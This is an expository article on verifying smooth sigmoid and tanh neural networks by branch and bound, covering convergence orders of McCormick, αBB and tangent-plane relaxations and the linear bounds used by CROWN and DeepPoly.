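# Convergence order of relaxations and the number of boxes needed to verify smooth neural networks

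## How a smooth network is verified by dividing boxes

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given region. The region is usually a box, which is a product of intervals, one for each input. A common property is that an output stays below a threshold. For networks built from smooth functions, a verifier computes an upper bound on the output over the box. If the bound is too high to prove the property, the verifier divides the box into smaller boxes and bounds the output over each. The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, and the convergence order of the bounding method measures how quickly. The number of boxes a proof needs depends on this order, the number of inputs and certain constants.

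In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study a typical case, a small network that steers a quadrotor aircraft past two spherical obstacles. The network has six inputs, two layers of 32 neurons, and three outputs. To show that the aircraft cannot hit an obstacle, they take a box of starting states and bound where the aircraft can be one time step later. This means bounding the maximum of a function over a box. Verifying the robustness of an image classifier takes the same form. The box contains all images that differ from a given picture by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property to verify is that the correct label keeps the highest score.

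### Smooth networks have no linear pieces

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Two classic smooth activations are the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)), which has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. The most common non-smooth activation is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which is two straight pieces joined at zero.

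Those straight pieces make exact verification possible in principle for ReLU networks. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a single affine map, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, and an affine map is easy to check on a box. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N activation patterns, so a search through them eventually ends with an exact answer, although the number of patterns can be extremely large.

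Tanh is curved on every interval, however short, so restricting a tanh neuron to a narrower range brings its curve closer to a straight line but never makes it one. The network therefore can't be divided into finitely many cases in which it is exactly linear, and some error remains after every division.

It is an open question in logic whether any algorithm could always give an exact answer for such networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that exact verification of networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is decidable if and only if an algorithm exists that settles every statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and *Tameness and Complexity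 in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists a positive answer as a conjecture.

The usual solution is to allow a tolerance. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a version in which the verifier must reject the network if some input brings the output within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and must accept it if every input keeps the output more than 2δ away. Nothing is required of the verifier in between. This version is decidable, but the paper proves that it is NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks even when no hidden layer has more than six neurons, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

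A very small network will serve as the running example. It has one input, two tanh neurons, and output

f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5).

The graph is a symmetric bump with a maximum of about 0.924 at x = 0, falling to about 0.443 at x = 1 and 0.081 at x = 2. The property to verify is that f stays below a threshold c on an interval of inputs around 0. With c = 2, the property should be easy to verify. With c = 0.93, it is still true, but the margin is less than 0.006, so a verifier whose bounds are off by more than that near the peak will fail to prove it. With c = 0.9, it is false, and x = 0 is a counterexample.

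### Branch and bound

Bounding and dividing is called branch and bound. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) gives a version for minimisation that is simple enough to follow completely. The equivalent for maximisation is as follows.

1. Bound. For each box, compute a number that f certainly does not exceed there. Also evaluate f at the centre of the box. The maximum over the whole region is at least as large as the best value found at any centre, and at most as large as the highest upper bound of any box.
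2. Discard. Drop every box whose upper bound lies below the best value found so far, since the maximum cannot be in it.
3. Divide. Take the boxes with the highest upper bounds and cut each in half across its longest side. These boxes come first because the overall upper bound cannot fall until theirs do.
4. Stop when the overall upper bound exceeds the best value found by less than the tolerance ε. Otherwise start again with the new boxes.

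If the aim is only to compare f with a threshold c, the search can often end early. It can stop once the overall upper bound falls below c, which proves the property, or once it finds a box centre where f ≥ c, which refutes it. The verifier may also drop any box whose upper bound is below c, regardless of the best value found so far. The tolerance ε matters when c is so close to the true maximum that the gap shrinks to ε before the search proves or refutes the property.

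The bound in step 1 can come from many methods, and Entesari and colleagues use one of the cheapest. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region,

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance. L is thus a limit on how steep f can be. No point of a box is further from the centre than half the diagonal, so f cannot exceed its value at the centre by more than L/2 times the diagonal. The verifier needs to compute L only once, because a constant that is valid on the original box is valid on every part of it. The method is also sure to finish: once a box has a diagonal of at most 2ε/L, its upper bound and its centre value differ by at most ε.

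### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

Dividing the box of inputs, as above, is called input splitting. It suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes input splitting impractical for images. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so halving the range of every pixel once would give 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

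Neuron splitting divides the range of values entering a neuron's activation function. The verifier first computes a pre-activation interval for each neuron, which is a range certain to contain the weighted sum entering the activation function. It then picks a neuron, cuts its interval in two, and treats the halves as separate subproblems. A box here is a product of pre-activation intervals, one for each neuron. The cut restricts the inputs indirectly, since only some inputs produce a weighted sum in the chosen half. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a bounding method that treats each neuron on its own cannot exploit this restriction. Current verifiers include it using Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to build a constraint into a bound.

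Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the neuron exactly linear on each half, so zero is the only sensible place to split. A smooth neuron can be split anywhere, but it stays curved on both halves. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) choose the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two halves, and store the best points in a table before verification begins. Splitting can still help considerably. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, their verifier proved 28 of 100 hard image-classification cases without splitting and 58 with it, within a limit of 300 seconds per case.

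Some verifiers split both inputs and neurons. *BernBRS* (2026), a verifier for networks with polynomial activations, estimates which split would reduce the gap most, then splits either an input or a group of neurons. It nests the neuron splits, so splitting five neurons into three ranges each produces at most 11 subproblems instead of the usual 3^5 = 243.

Input splitting is the easier of the two to analyse because the width of a box directly measures the size of the remaining input region. Most of the theory of convergence order also concerns boxes of this kind.

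### Two ways to measure how fast bounds tighten

A relaxation of f on a box Z is a pair of simpler functions, ℓ below and u above:

ℓ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x) for every x in Z.

In the general theory ℓ is convex and u is concave, because the minimum of a convex function and the maximum of a concave one are comparatively easy to find. Neural network verifiers mostly use linear bounds, where ℓ and u are straight lines or planes that reach their extreme values at corners of the box. Interval bounds are cruder still, since ℓ and u are constants, obtained by passing ranges of numbers through the network. The tightest bounds are the envelopes, which are the tightest possible convex function below f and concave function above it. Finding an envelope is in general as hard as the original optimisation problem, so verifiers use looser bounds.

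The size of a box Z with sides [a₁, b₁], …, [aₙ, bₙ] is its width, the length of its longest side:

w(Z) = max over i of (bᵢ − aᵢ).

Kannan and Barton (2017) measure boxes this way in *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems*. Bompadre and Mitsos (2011), who extended convergence order from interval arithmetic to relaxations in *Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations*, use the diagonal. The diagonal is between w and √n times w, so the choice changes constants but not the order.

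The first kind of order concerns the range of the output. On the box Z the true range of f runs from min f to max f, while the relaxation gives a computed range from min ℓ to max u, which is at least as wide. The relaxation has Hausdorff order β if there is a constant τ such that, on every box Z in the region,

max{ min f − min ℓ, max u − max f } ≤ τ · w(Z)^β.

The name comes from the Hausdorff distance between two intervals, which is the distance between their left ends or between their right ends, whichever is larger.

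The second kind looks at every input. The relaxation has pointwise order γ if there is a constant τ such that, on every box Z and at every x in Z,

f(x) − ℓ(x) ≤ τ · w(Z)^γ and u(x) − f(x) ≤ τ · w(Z)^γ.

The prefactor τ may differ between the two definitions, but it must not depend on the box. On a bounded region, a method that satisfies either definition with exponent 2 also satisfies it with exponent 1 and a suitable τ, so "the order" of a method normally means the largest exponent for which the definition holds.

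The Lipschitz bound from *ReachLipBnB*, for example, overshoots the true maximum on a box by at most L/2 times the diagonal, which is at most (L√n/2) · w. The corresponding lower bound undershoots the true minimum by at most the same amount, so the Hausdorff order is at least 1, with prefactor L√n/2. If f has a peak inside the region, the order is exactly 1, because on a box centred at the peak the value at the centre is already the maximum and the bound overshoots it by the full L/2 times the diagonal.

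The Hausdorff and pointwise orders can be very different for the same relaxation. For example, a single tanh neuron on an interval [a, b] can be bounded by the constants tanh(a) and tanh(b). Since tanh is increasing, the computed range is exact and the Hausdorff error is zero. But at x = a the upper constant lies tanh(b) − tanh(a) above the function, which is roughly the interval's width for a short interval around 0, so the pointwise order is only 1. The Hausdorff error matters at the network's output, where the verifier compares a bound with a threshold. In earlier layers, the verifier adds up relaxations of many neurons that reach their extreme values at different inputs, so gaps that don't affect one neuron's range can loosen the bound on the sum. Bompadre and Mitsos worked out the general rules for this.

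### Slope and height

If the error were exactly τ · w^β, taking logarithms would give

log(error) = log τ + β · log w.

On a log-log plot of error against width, this is a straight line. Its slope is the order, and the prefactor sets its height at w = 1. Doubling the prefactor moves the whole line up by the same amount. Raising the order makes it steeper, so the error falls faster as the boxes shrink.

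Bompadre and Mitsos drew such plots for several small functions. For (z − z²)(log z + e^(−z)), on intervals shrinking towards 0.5, the errors of interval bounds lie along a line of slope 1. McCormick relaxations build a relaxation of a formula from relaxations of its parts, and their errors lie along a line of slope 2.

A method of higher order can still give looser bounds on large boxes, because lines of different slope cross. On a test function of two variables, Bompadre and Mitsos compared McCormick relaxations with αBB relaxations, which add a quadratic term just strong enough to make the function convex or concave. They recomputed the strength of that term for each box. The αBB bounds were much looser on large boxes, but they tightened faster as the boxes shrank and were the tighter of the two below a side length of about 0.075. Convergence order describes how bounds behave as boxes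 become very small, and it can't be used to predict whether a verifier will need boxes that small.

Suppose that on a box of width w, one method has error w and another has error 10w². The errors are equal at w = 0.1. For a tolerance of 0.5, the first method can use boxes of width 0.5, while the second needs boxes of width about 0.22. For a tolerance of 0.001, the first needs width 0.001 and the second only 0.01, so covering an interval of length 1 takes 1,000 boxes with the first method and 100 with the second. With six inputs, as in the quadrotor controller, a full grid would take 10^18 boxes with the first method and 10^12 with the second.

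Branch and bound rarely needs the full grid. In the running example with c = 0.93, it can discard the flanks of the bump while the boxes there are still wide, and only the neighbourhood of x = 0 needs narrow ones. The number of boxes this saves depends on both the bounds and the shape of the function near its maximum. The question is how many boxes a verifier must examine before the gap falls below ε, given the relaxation's order, its constants and the number of inputs.

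## General theorems on how fast relaxation error shrinks

A verifier has good relaxations for the simple parts of a network, such as a single tanh, and combines them by fixed rules into a relaxation of the whole. The convergence order of the final bound therefore depends on how each rule affects the order of the parts. McCormick devised the best-studied rules in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (1976) to bound a complicated function from below. Bompadre and Mitsos worked out how these rules affect convergence order in a paper published online in February 2011 and in print in 2012, and others have since extended their work.

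### McCormick's rules

The rules apply to factorable functions, which are functions built from a finite number of additions, multiplications and one-variable functions. Sigmoid and tanh networks are factorable, since each neuron applies a one-variable function to a weighted sum.

If g₁ and g₂ have relaxations (ℓ₁, u₁) and (ℓ₂, u₂) on a box Z, McCormick relaxes the sum g₁ + g₂ by adding these relaxations. The function ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ is convex and lies below the sum, while u₁ + u₂ is concave and lies above it. A positive weight on a term scales its relaxation, and a negative weight also swaps the upper and lower functions.

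A product also needs constants with a₁ ≤ g₁ ≤ b₁ and a₂ ≤ g₂ ≤ b₂ on the box. Since (g₁ − a₁)(g₂ − a₂) cannot be negative, multiplying out gives

g₁g₂ ≥ a₂g₁ + a₁g₂ − a₁a₂.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, so the sum rule gives a convex function below it. The inequality (b₁ − g₁)(b₂ − g₂) ≥ 0 gives another. McCormick uses their pointwise maximum, which is also convex, as the lower relaxation. The upper relaxation follows similarly from (g₁ − a₁)(b₂ − g₂) ≥ 0 and (b₁ − g₁)(g₂ − a₂) ≥ 0.

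A worked example appears in McCormick (1985), *Global Solutions to Factorable Nonlinear Optimization Problems Using Separable Programming Techniques*. The function is

erf(x₁ + x₂) + sin(x₁) · e^(−x₂/2),

with both variables between 0 and 10. Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. On [0, 20] it is concave, so its convex envelope is the chord, which has height 0.05(x₁ + x₂). The convex envelope of the sine on [0, 10] has three pieces. A straight line falls from the origin until it touches the sine at about 4.49, the envelope then follows the trough of the sine to about 4.80, and a second straight line rises to the value at 10. The product rule combines this envelope with bounds on the exponential. The resulting convex function has its minimum at about (4.66, 0), and the original function has its minimum at about (4.71, 0).

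The remaining rule covers a composition F(f(x)), where F has one variable. It uses a relaxation (ℓ_f, u_f) of the inner function, an interval T that contains every value of ℓ_f and u_f on the box, and a relaxation (ℓ_F, u_F) of F on T. At a given x, f(x) lies between ℓ_f(x) and u_f(x), and McCormick evaluates ℓ_F at the point in that range where it is smallest. That point is the middle value of ℓ_f(x), u_f(x) and the point where ℓ_F has its minimum on T. If ℓ_F is increasing, as a sensible lower relaxation of tanh is, the point is ℓ_f(x) and the lower bound is ℓ_F(ℓ_f(x)).

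In a network, f is the weighted sum entering a neuron, F is the activation function and T is the pre-activation interval.

### Smooth functions and pointwise order two

Pointwise order is the more demanding of the two kinds. Bompadre and Mitsos prove that a relaxation with pointwise order γ has Hausdorff order at least γ. To see why, let x̂ be a point where ℓ takes its minimum on Z. The minimum of f is at most f(x̂), so

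min f − min ℓ ≤ f(x̂) − ℓ(x̂) ≤ τ · w(Z)^γ.

The same argument works for the maximum. The converse fails, as the constant bounds on tanh showed.

For smooth functions pointwise order has a ceiling. If f is nonlinear and has continuous second derivatives, no pair of a convex lower function and a concave upper function has pointwise order above two. The proof for one input takes a few lines. Somewhere f has a nonzero second derivative. Suppose it is at least M > 0 around a point x₀, and take the box [x₀ − h, x₀ + h], which has width w = 2h. A concave function is at least as high at the midpoint as the average of its values at the ends, so

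u(x₀) ≥ ½[u(x₀ − h) + u(x₀ + h)] ≥ ½[f(x₀ − h) + f(x₀ + h)] ≥ f(x₀) + M·h²/2 = f(x₀) + M·w²/8.

The gap at x₀ is therefore at least M·w²/8 on every sufficiently small box around x₀, so no bound of the form τ·w^γ with γ > 2 can hold. If the second derivative is negative, the same argument applies to ℓ. If f has several inputs, the argument applies along a line in a direction in which f curves.

This theorem also applies to linear bounds, because a straight line is both convex and concave. No choice of slopes gives them a pointwise order above two on a smooth neuron. The theorem does not limit Hausdorff order, so Taylor-based bounds could have a Hausdorff order above two.

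The ceiling applies to the lower and upper relaxations as a pair. Kannan and Barton point out that one of them alone can have arbitrarily high pointwise order, since a convex function is its own perfect lower relaxation. This matters because verification often needs only one of the two. The running example f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5) is concave for x between about −0.75 and 0.75. On boxes in that region, f can serve as its own upper relaxation, and all of the unavoidable error is then in the lower relaxation, which isn't needed to prove f < c.

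The ceiling also applies to the region as a whole, and the error can shrink faster around single points. Bompadre and Mitsos give the example of z⁴ on [−1, 1], with z⁴ itself as the lower relaxation and the larger of its values at the two endpoints of each box as the upper. The error shrinks like the fourth power of the width on boxes that contain 0, but only in proportion to the width on boxes [1 − h, 1].

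Order two is always within reach for functions with continuous second derivatives. The αBB relaxation, due to Christodoulos Floudas and coworkers, subtracts a quadratic from f:

ℓ(x) = f(x) − α · Σᵢ (xᵢ − aᵢ)(bᵢ − xᵢ).

The sum is zero at the corners of the box and positive inside, so ℓ lies below f. Subtracting the sum adds 2α to the second derivative along each axis, and a large enough α makes ℓ convex. In their numerical examples, Bompadre and Mitsos computed such an α from interval bounds on the second derivatives and Gershgorin's theorem, by which the eigenvalues of a matrix lie in discs around its diagonal entries. Adding the sum instead of subtracting it gives the upper relaxation.

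Each product (xᵢ − aᵢ)(bᵢ − xᵢ) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals a quarter of the squared side length. With n inputs, the gap is therefore at most (αn/4) · w², so the pointwise convergence order is two, with a prefactor that grows with the number of inputs.

In the running example, the second derivative of f never exceeds 0.55, so α = 0.275 makes the upper relaxation concave everywhere. On a box of width w centred at the peak, the upper bound overshoots by about 0.069w². Proving f < 0.93 requires an overshoot below 0.0058, so the box can be about 0.29 wide. A verifier that recomputes α for each box does better. Near the peak, f is already concave, so the upper relaxation can use α = 0, which makes its bound exact.

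An envelope is at least as tight as any other relaxation, including αBB, so the envelopes of a function with continuous second derivatives have pointwise order at least two. If the function is nonlinear, the order is exactly two, because it cannot be higher. The range computed from the envelopes is exact, because the constant min f is a convex function that never exceeds f, so the convex envelope cannot fall below it. The pointwise order still matters when a verifier adds the envelopes of several parts.

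Relaxations of functions with kinks converge more slowly than those of smooth functions. Kannan and Barton show that the envelopes of a function with a finite Lipschitz constant have pointwise order at least one, since the constants min f and max f achieve that. For a ReLU on [−w/2, w/2], order one is also the best possible, because any concave function above the ReLU is at least w/4 at zero, where the ReLU is zero.

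### Adding exact ranges gives order one

The sum of two relaxations with high Hausdorff order can have low Hausdorff order. Bompadre and Mitsos give the example z + (−z), which is zero for every z. On the box [−h, h], the constants −h and h give the exact range of both z and −z, so each term has zero Hausdorff error on every box. The sum rule gives the range [−2h, 2h] instead of zero. The error is 2h, the full width of the box, so the sum has Hausdorff order of only one.

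The two terms reach their extremes at different inputs, and the constants do not indicate which inputs those are. If each term were its own relaxation, the relaxations z and −z would sum to exactly zero.

The running example has the same structure. On a box [−w/2, w/2], tanh(x + 0.5) is largest at the right end and −tanh(x − 0.5) is largest at the left end. The two maxima sum to 2·tanh(0.5 + w/2), which exceeds the true peak by about 0.79w. Proving f < 0.93 this way requires a box around the peak narrower than about 0.0073. McCormick's sum rule can instead add the two terms' upper envelopes. On [−0.5, 0.5] both terms are concave, so each is its own upper envelope and the envelopes sum to f. This one box is therefore enough for the proof.

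Products behave the same way. Bompadre and Mitsos take (1 + z)(1 − z) = 1 − z² on [−h, h] and again bound each factor by its exact range, from 1 − h to 1 + h. The true maximum of the product is 1, but the product rule gives an upper bound of (1 + h)², which is too high by more than 2h.

Pointwise order fares much better. For a sum, the gap at any input is the sum of the two gaps there, at most τ₁·w^γ₁ + τ₂·w^γ₂, and the term with the smaller exponent dominates on small boxes. For a product, start from the identity

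g₁g₂ = (g₁ − a₁)(g₂ − a₂) + a₂g₁ + a₁g₂ − a₁a₂.

McCormick's lower relaxation drops the first term. If g₁ and g₂ have Lipschitz constants and the constants a₁ and a₂ come from range estimates of order at least one, each factor of the dropped term is at most a constant times w, so the term is at most a constant times w². The remaining error is at most |a₂| times the gap for g₁ plus |a₁| times the gap for g₂. The product therefore keeps the smaller of the two pointwise orders, up to a maximum of two. This limit holds even for z · z with exact relaxations of both factors. On [−h, h], where w = 2h, the lower relaxation at zero is −h², an error of w²/4.

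The table lists the orders that the rules guarantee for functions with finite Lipschitz constants. Subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two terms or factors, f and F to the inner and outer functions, and T to the range estimate for f.

| Operation | Pointwise order | Hausdorff order |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, g₁ + g₂ | min{γ₁, γ₂} | can be as low as 1, however high β₁ and β₂ are |
| Product, g₁ · g₂ | min{γ₁, γ₂, 2}, if γ₁ and γ₂ are at least 1 and the range estimates for g₁ and g₂ have order at least 1 | can be as low as 1, however high β₁ and β₂ are |
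| Composition, F(f(x)) | min{γ_f, γ_F}, if the range estimate T has order at least 1 | min{β_T, β_F}, if β_T is at least 1 |

Bompadre and Mitsos give examples to show that these guarantees are sharp. For particular functions, the error can still shrink faster than guaranteed, as it does at the peak of the running example.

### A crude pre-activation interval can still give order two

The two entries for compositions depend differently on T, which in a network is the pre-activation interval. Verifiers often compute such intervals with interval arithmetic, which generally has Hausdorff order one.

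The Hausdorff theorem bounds the range of F(f(x)) by the range of F's relaxation over the whole of T. Two errors add up: the error of that relaxation on T, and the error that arises because T is wider than the true range of f. Let M_F be the Lipschitz constant of F, and let C be a constant such that the width of T is at most C·w. The total is at most

τ_F · (C·w)^β_F + M_F · τ_T · w^β_T.

If T has order one, the second term shrinks only in proportion to w. The theorem then guarantees no more than order one for the composition, even with a better relaxation of F or f.

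The pointwise theorem follows one input x at a time. McCormick's rule evaluates ℓ_F at a point m that lies between ℓ_f(x) and u_f(x), so m is within τ_f·w^γ_f of the true value f(x). The error splits as

F(f(x)) − ℓ_F(m) = [F(f(x)) − F(m)] + [F(m) − ℓ_F(m)] ≤ M_F · τ_f · w^γ_f + τ_F · (C·w)^γ_F.

The interval T now matters only through its width, which has to shrink in proportion to the box, so order one is enough. If the relaxations of f and F both have pointwise order two, so does the composition. By the first theorem of this kind, its Hausdorff order is also at least two.

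Two of Bompadre and Mitsos's examples differ only in the outer function. The inner function is f(z) = z − z² − 0.25 on [0.5 − h, 0.5 + h], where its true range is [−h², 0]. Interval arithmetic treats z and z² as unrelated and gives T = [−2h − h², 2h − h²], which has an error of order one. Both examples relax f using its envelopes, which have pointwise order two.

With F(x) = |x|, the true maximum of the composition is h², while McCormick's upper bound is 2h, the width w of the box. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so its relaxation has only pointwise order one, and the error from the crude interval T carries over fully into the bound. With F(x) = x², the true maximum is h⁴ and the upper bound is about 4h², or w². The error shrinks quadratically even though T is just as crude.

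Tanh and sigmoid behave like the square in this respect. A verifier that uses relaxations of pointwise order two for each neuron can keep order two through a composition, even if it computes the pre-activation intervals with plain interval arithmetic. A crude interval still makes the prefactor larger. If T is twice as wide as necessary, the second term of the pointwise bound can be four times as large.

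### Compositions with several inner functions

McCormick's composition rule allows only one inner function. In 2014, Tsoukalas and Mitsos extended it to functions F(f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)), so that a product, for example, can be treated as an outer function of two variables. Their relaxation of a product is at least as tight as McCormick's and sometimes tighter.

Najman and Mitsos (2016) extended the convergence analysis to this setting in *Convergence analysis of multivariate McCormick relaxations*. The order of the composition is again the smallest of the orders of the inner range estimates and the outer relaxation. For Hausdorff order, they also need a quantity they call the enclosure order of the image of the inner functions. The example z + (−z) suggests why exact ranges are not enough. As z runs from −h to h, the pair (z, −z) moves along a diagonal line, but the box formed from the two exact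 ranges is a square. The largest sum in the square is 2h, at a corner that no input reaches.

Najman and Mitsos report in a conference summary, *McCormick Relaxations* (2015), that sums converge at the same rate under the multivariate rule as under McCormick's, while products and minima can converge at a higher rate. Ordinary sigmoid and tanh layers consist of sums and one-variable functions, so the higher rates matter more for networks that multiply neurons together or take minima.

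### Replacing a curved relaxation by a tangent plane

McCormick and αBB relaxations are generally curved, so finding their extreme values over a box requires solving an optimisation problem. A plane that touches a convex lower relaxation from below is also a valid lower bound on f, and minimising it takes much less computation because its minimum over a box is at a corner. The plane is looser than the relaxation it replaces, but under mild conditions it still converges with order two.

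Khan proved this in earlier work, and *Convergence of Subtangent-Based Relaxations of Nonlinear Programs* (Cao, Song and Khan, 2019) restates and extends the theorem. It requires that the gradient of f have a local Lipschitz constant, that the original relaxation have pointwise order two, and that the point of tangency stay away from the edge of the box. The point must lie in a copy of the box shrunk towards the centre by a factor below one that is the same for all boxes. The midpoint always qualifies. The relaxation may have kinks, and at a kink any plane that touches it from below will do.

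A short argument shows why the midpoint works. Let c be the midpoint, x any point of the box and x′ = 2c − x its mirror image, which is also in the box. Let t be a plane that touches the lower relaxation ℓ at c. The plane lies below ℓ, and so below f, at x′. Since t(c) = ℓ(c) is the average of t(x) and t(x′),

f(x) − t(x) = f(x) + t(x′) − 2ℓ(c) ≤ f(x) + f(x′) − 2ℓ(c).

The original relaxation has ℓ(c) ≥ f(c) − τ·w². If K is a curvature bound for f, then f(x) + f(x′) − 2f(c) is at most K times the squared distance from c to x, which is at most K·n·w²/4. The gap between f and the plane is therefore at most (2τ + K·n/4) · w², which is still of order two but with a larger prefactor.

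The argument fails at the edge of the box because the mirror image falls outside it. For example, let f be zero, and on the box [0, w], with w below ½, let ℓ(x) be the larger of −x and −w². The function ℓ is convex and never more than w² below f, so it has pointwise order two. But its tangent line at x = 0 is −x, which is w below f at x = w. The tangent at the midpoint is the constant −w². Khan also proved that the restriction is unnecessary if the relaxations are continuously differentiable in a suitably uniform sense.

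In the running example, f is its own upper relaxation on the box [0, w] for small w, and its maximum there is at the left end. The tangent line at the midpoint exceeds that maximum by about 0.18w², so a verifier using the tangent can prove f < 0.93 on this box only if w is below about 0.18. The curved relaxation, which is f itself, gives the exact maximum.

Cao, Song and Khan extend the result to several planes. If the relaxations also have finite Lipschitz constants, the maximum of any number of tangent planes has order two as long as one of them touches at a suitably central point, since the other planes can only tighten the bound. Extra planes make the linear programs larger. On a bearing-design problem with 14 variables, eight planes gave the shortest solution time among the numbers they tried.

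### Constraints can reduce the order

All the theorems so far concern a function on a box with no other constraints. Neuron splitting adds constraints on the weighted sums inside the network. In deeper layers such a sum is a nonlinear function of the input, so a verifier may have to relax the constraint as well as the output.

Cao, Song and Khan show that order two for every function involved does not guarantee order two for the constrained bound. Their example minimises z on the box [−h, 0] subject to z² ≤ 0. Only z = 0 satisfies the constraint, so the true minimum is 0. The lower relaxation z² − h² has pointwise order two, but every z in the box satisfies the relaxed constraint. The computed minimum is therefore −h, and the error equals the width of the box. The error is this large because z² is so flat at zero that loosening the constraint by h² lets z move by h.

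Kannan and Barton prove that constrained bounds reach at least order one if the objective and the constraints have finite Lipschitz constants and relaxations of pointwise order at least one. With relaxations of pointwise order two, they prove order two in several cases, including at Slater points, where every inequality constraint holds strictly, and at points that satisfy the standard Lagrange multiplier conditions for an optimum. The point z = 0 in the example is neither. Cao, Song and Khan give stricter conditions that guarantee order two throughout. One of these conditions is that the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality at the optimum are linearly independent.

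### Large boxes

Kannan and Barton prove that the order of a relaxation depends only on its error on small boxes. Suppose a relaxation has error at most τ·w^γ on boxes of width w up to some δ, and error at most M on all wider boxes. Then the relaxation has order γ on the whole region, with prefactor τ + M/δ^γ. This holds because (w/δ)^γ exceeds one on a box wider than δ, so M is less than (M/δ^γ) · w^γ.

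The theorem is correct, but its bound can be nearly useless on wide boxes. If the quadratic behaviour begins only at box width δ = 0.01 and the error never exceeds 1, the prefactor is at least 10,000. With a prefactor of 10,000, the bound on a box of width 0.5 is 2,500, even though the error is already known to be at most 1.

McCormick's 1985 example shows how loose a good construction can be on a wide box. The variables run from 0 to 10, and the underestimator has its minimum in almost the right place, but its value there is about −0.77, while the true minimum is about 0. The original problem also had the constraint (x₁ + x₂)² ≥ 10, from which McCormick derived the weaker condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5. This let him bound erf on [0.5, 20] instead of [0, 20], which raised the lower bound to about −0.38 and closed about half of the gap without dividing the box or changing the convergence order.

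Bompadre and Mitsos end their paper with this limitation and propose studying how the error grows as a box widens, because solvers need tight relaxations on large boxes to avoid dividing them. For a particular activation function, that growth can be calculated directly.

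## The order of the usual linear bounds on sigmoid and tanh

For a single neuron, the box is its pre-activation interval [l, u], with width w = u − l. Sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so valid linear bounds are easy to find and their error is easy to calculate. Below, g stands for either function.

### How verifiers choose the two lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced the verifier CROWN, whose rules many later tools follow. On an interval above zero, both curves are concave, so the chord (the straight line joining the two ends of the curve) lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. CROWN therefore uses the chord as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound. Below zero, the curves are convex, so the chord is the upper bound and a tangent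 is the lower bound.

If the interval contains zero in its interior, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the curve to a point d ≥ 0 where it touches the curve as a tangent. The point d solves

g′(d) = (g(d) − g(l)) / (d − l),

which CROWN does by binary search. If d would lie beyond u, the chord is a valid upper line and CROWN uses that instead. The lower line is the mirror image, drawn from the right end to a tangent point at or below zero.

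*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, a verifier that does not need the search. On an interval containing zero, both of its lines have slope min(g′(l), g′(u)). The lower line passes through the left end of the curve and the upper line through the right end. The curve's slope rises until zero and falls afterwards, so it is smallest at one of the two ends. The curve therefore climbs at least as fast as the lower line everywhere and stays above it. On an interval to one side of zero, DeepPoly uses the chord and the tangent at an endpoint.

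According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), DeepPoly took this rule from an earlier verifier, DeepZ, and CROWN's lines are tighter when the interval contains zero. For example, tanh is almost flat at the right end of [−1, 3], so DeepPoly's lines have a slope of only 0.01, and the lower one is 1.72 below the curve there. CROWN's lower line is never more than 0.65 below the curve.

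*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also avoids the search, but compares the slope at each end with the slope of the chord. If the curve is flatter than the chord at both ends, the upper line is the tangent at the right end and the lower line is the tangent at the left end. If it is flatter at only one end, the tangent at that end is one bound and the chord is the other. On [−1, 3], the lower line is at most 0.68 below tanh, nearly as good as CROWN's.

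Recent papers still use the two older rules. *Certified but Private* (2026) builds cryptographic proofs of robustness on CROWN's linear bounds, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) adapts DeepPoly's rule to networks whose stored weights an attacker can alter.

### The gap between the lines and the curve

Let M be the largest absolute value of the second derivative g″ on the interval. By Taylor's theorem, a tangent at p differs from the curve at x by at most M(x − p)²/2. If p is the midpoint, x is at most w/2 away, so the gap is at most Mw²/8. If p is an endpoint, x can be w away, and the gap can reach Mw²/2.

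The chord takes one more step. Fix a point x strictly between l and u, and choose the number K that makes the function

φ(z) = g(z) − chord(z) − K(z − l)(z − u)

zero at z = x. It is also zero at l and u. Between any two zeros of a smooth function its derivative has a zero, so φ′ has at least two zeros and φ″ has at least one, at some point ξ. Since φ″ = g″ − 2K, it follows that K = g″(ξ)/2 and

g(x) − chord(x) = ½ g″(ξ)(x − l)(x − u).

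The product (x − l)(u − x) is at most w²/4, so the gap is at most Mw²/8, the same bound as for the midpoint tangent.

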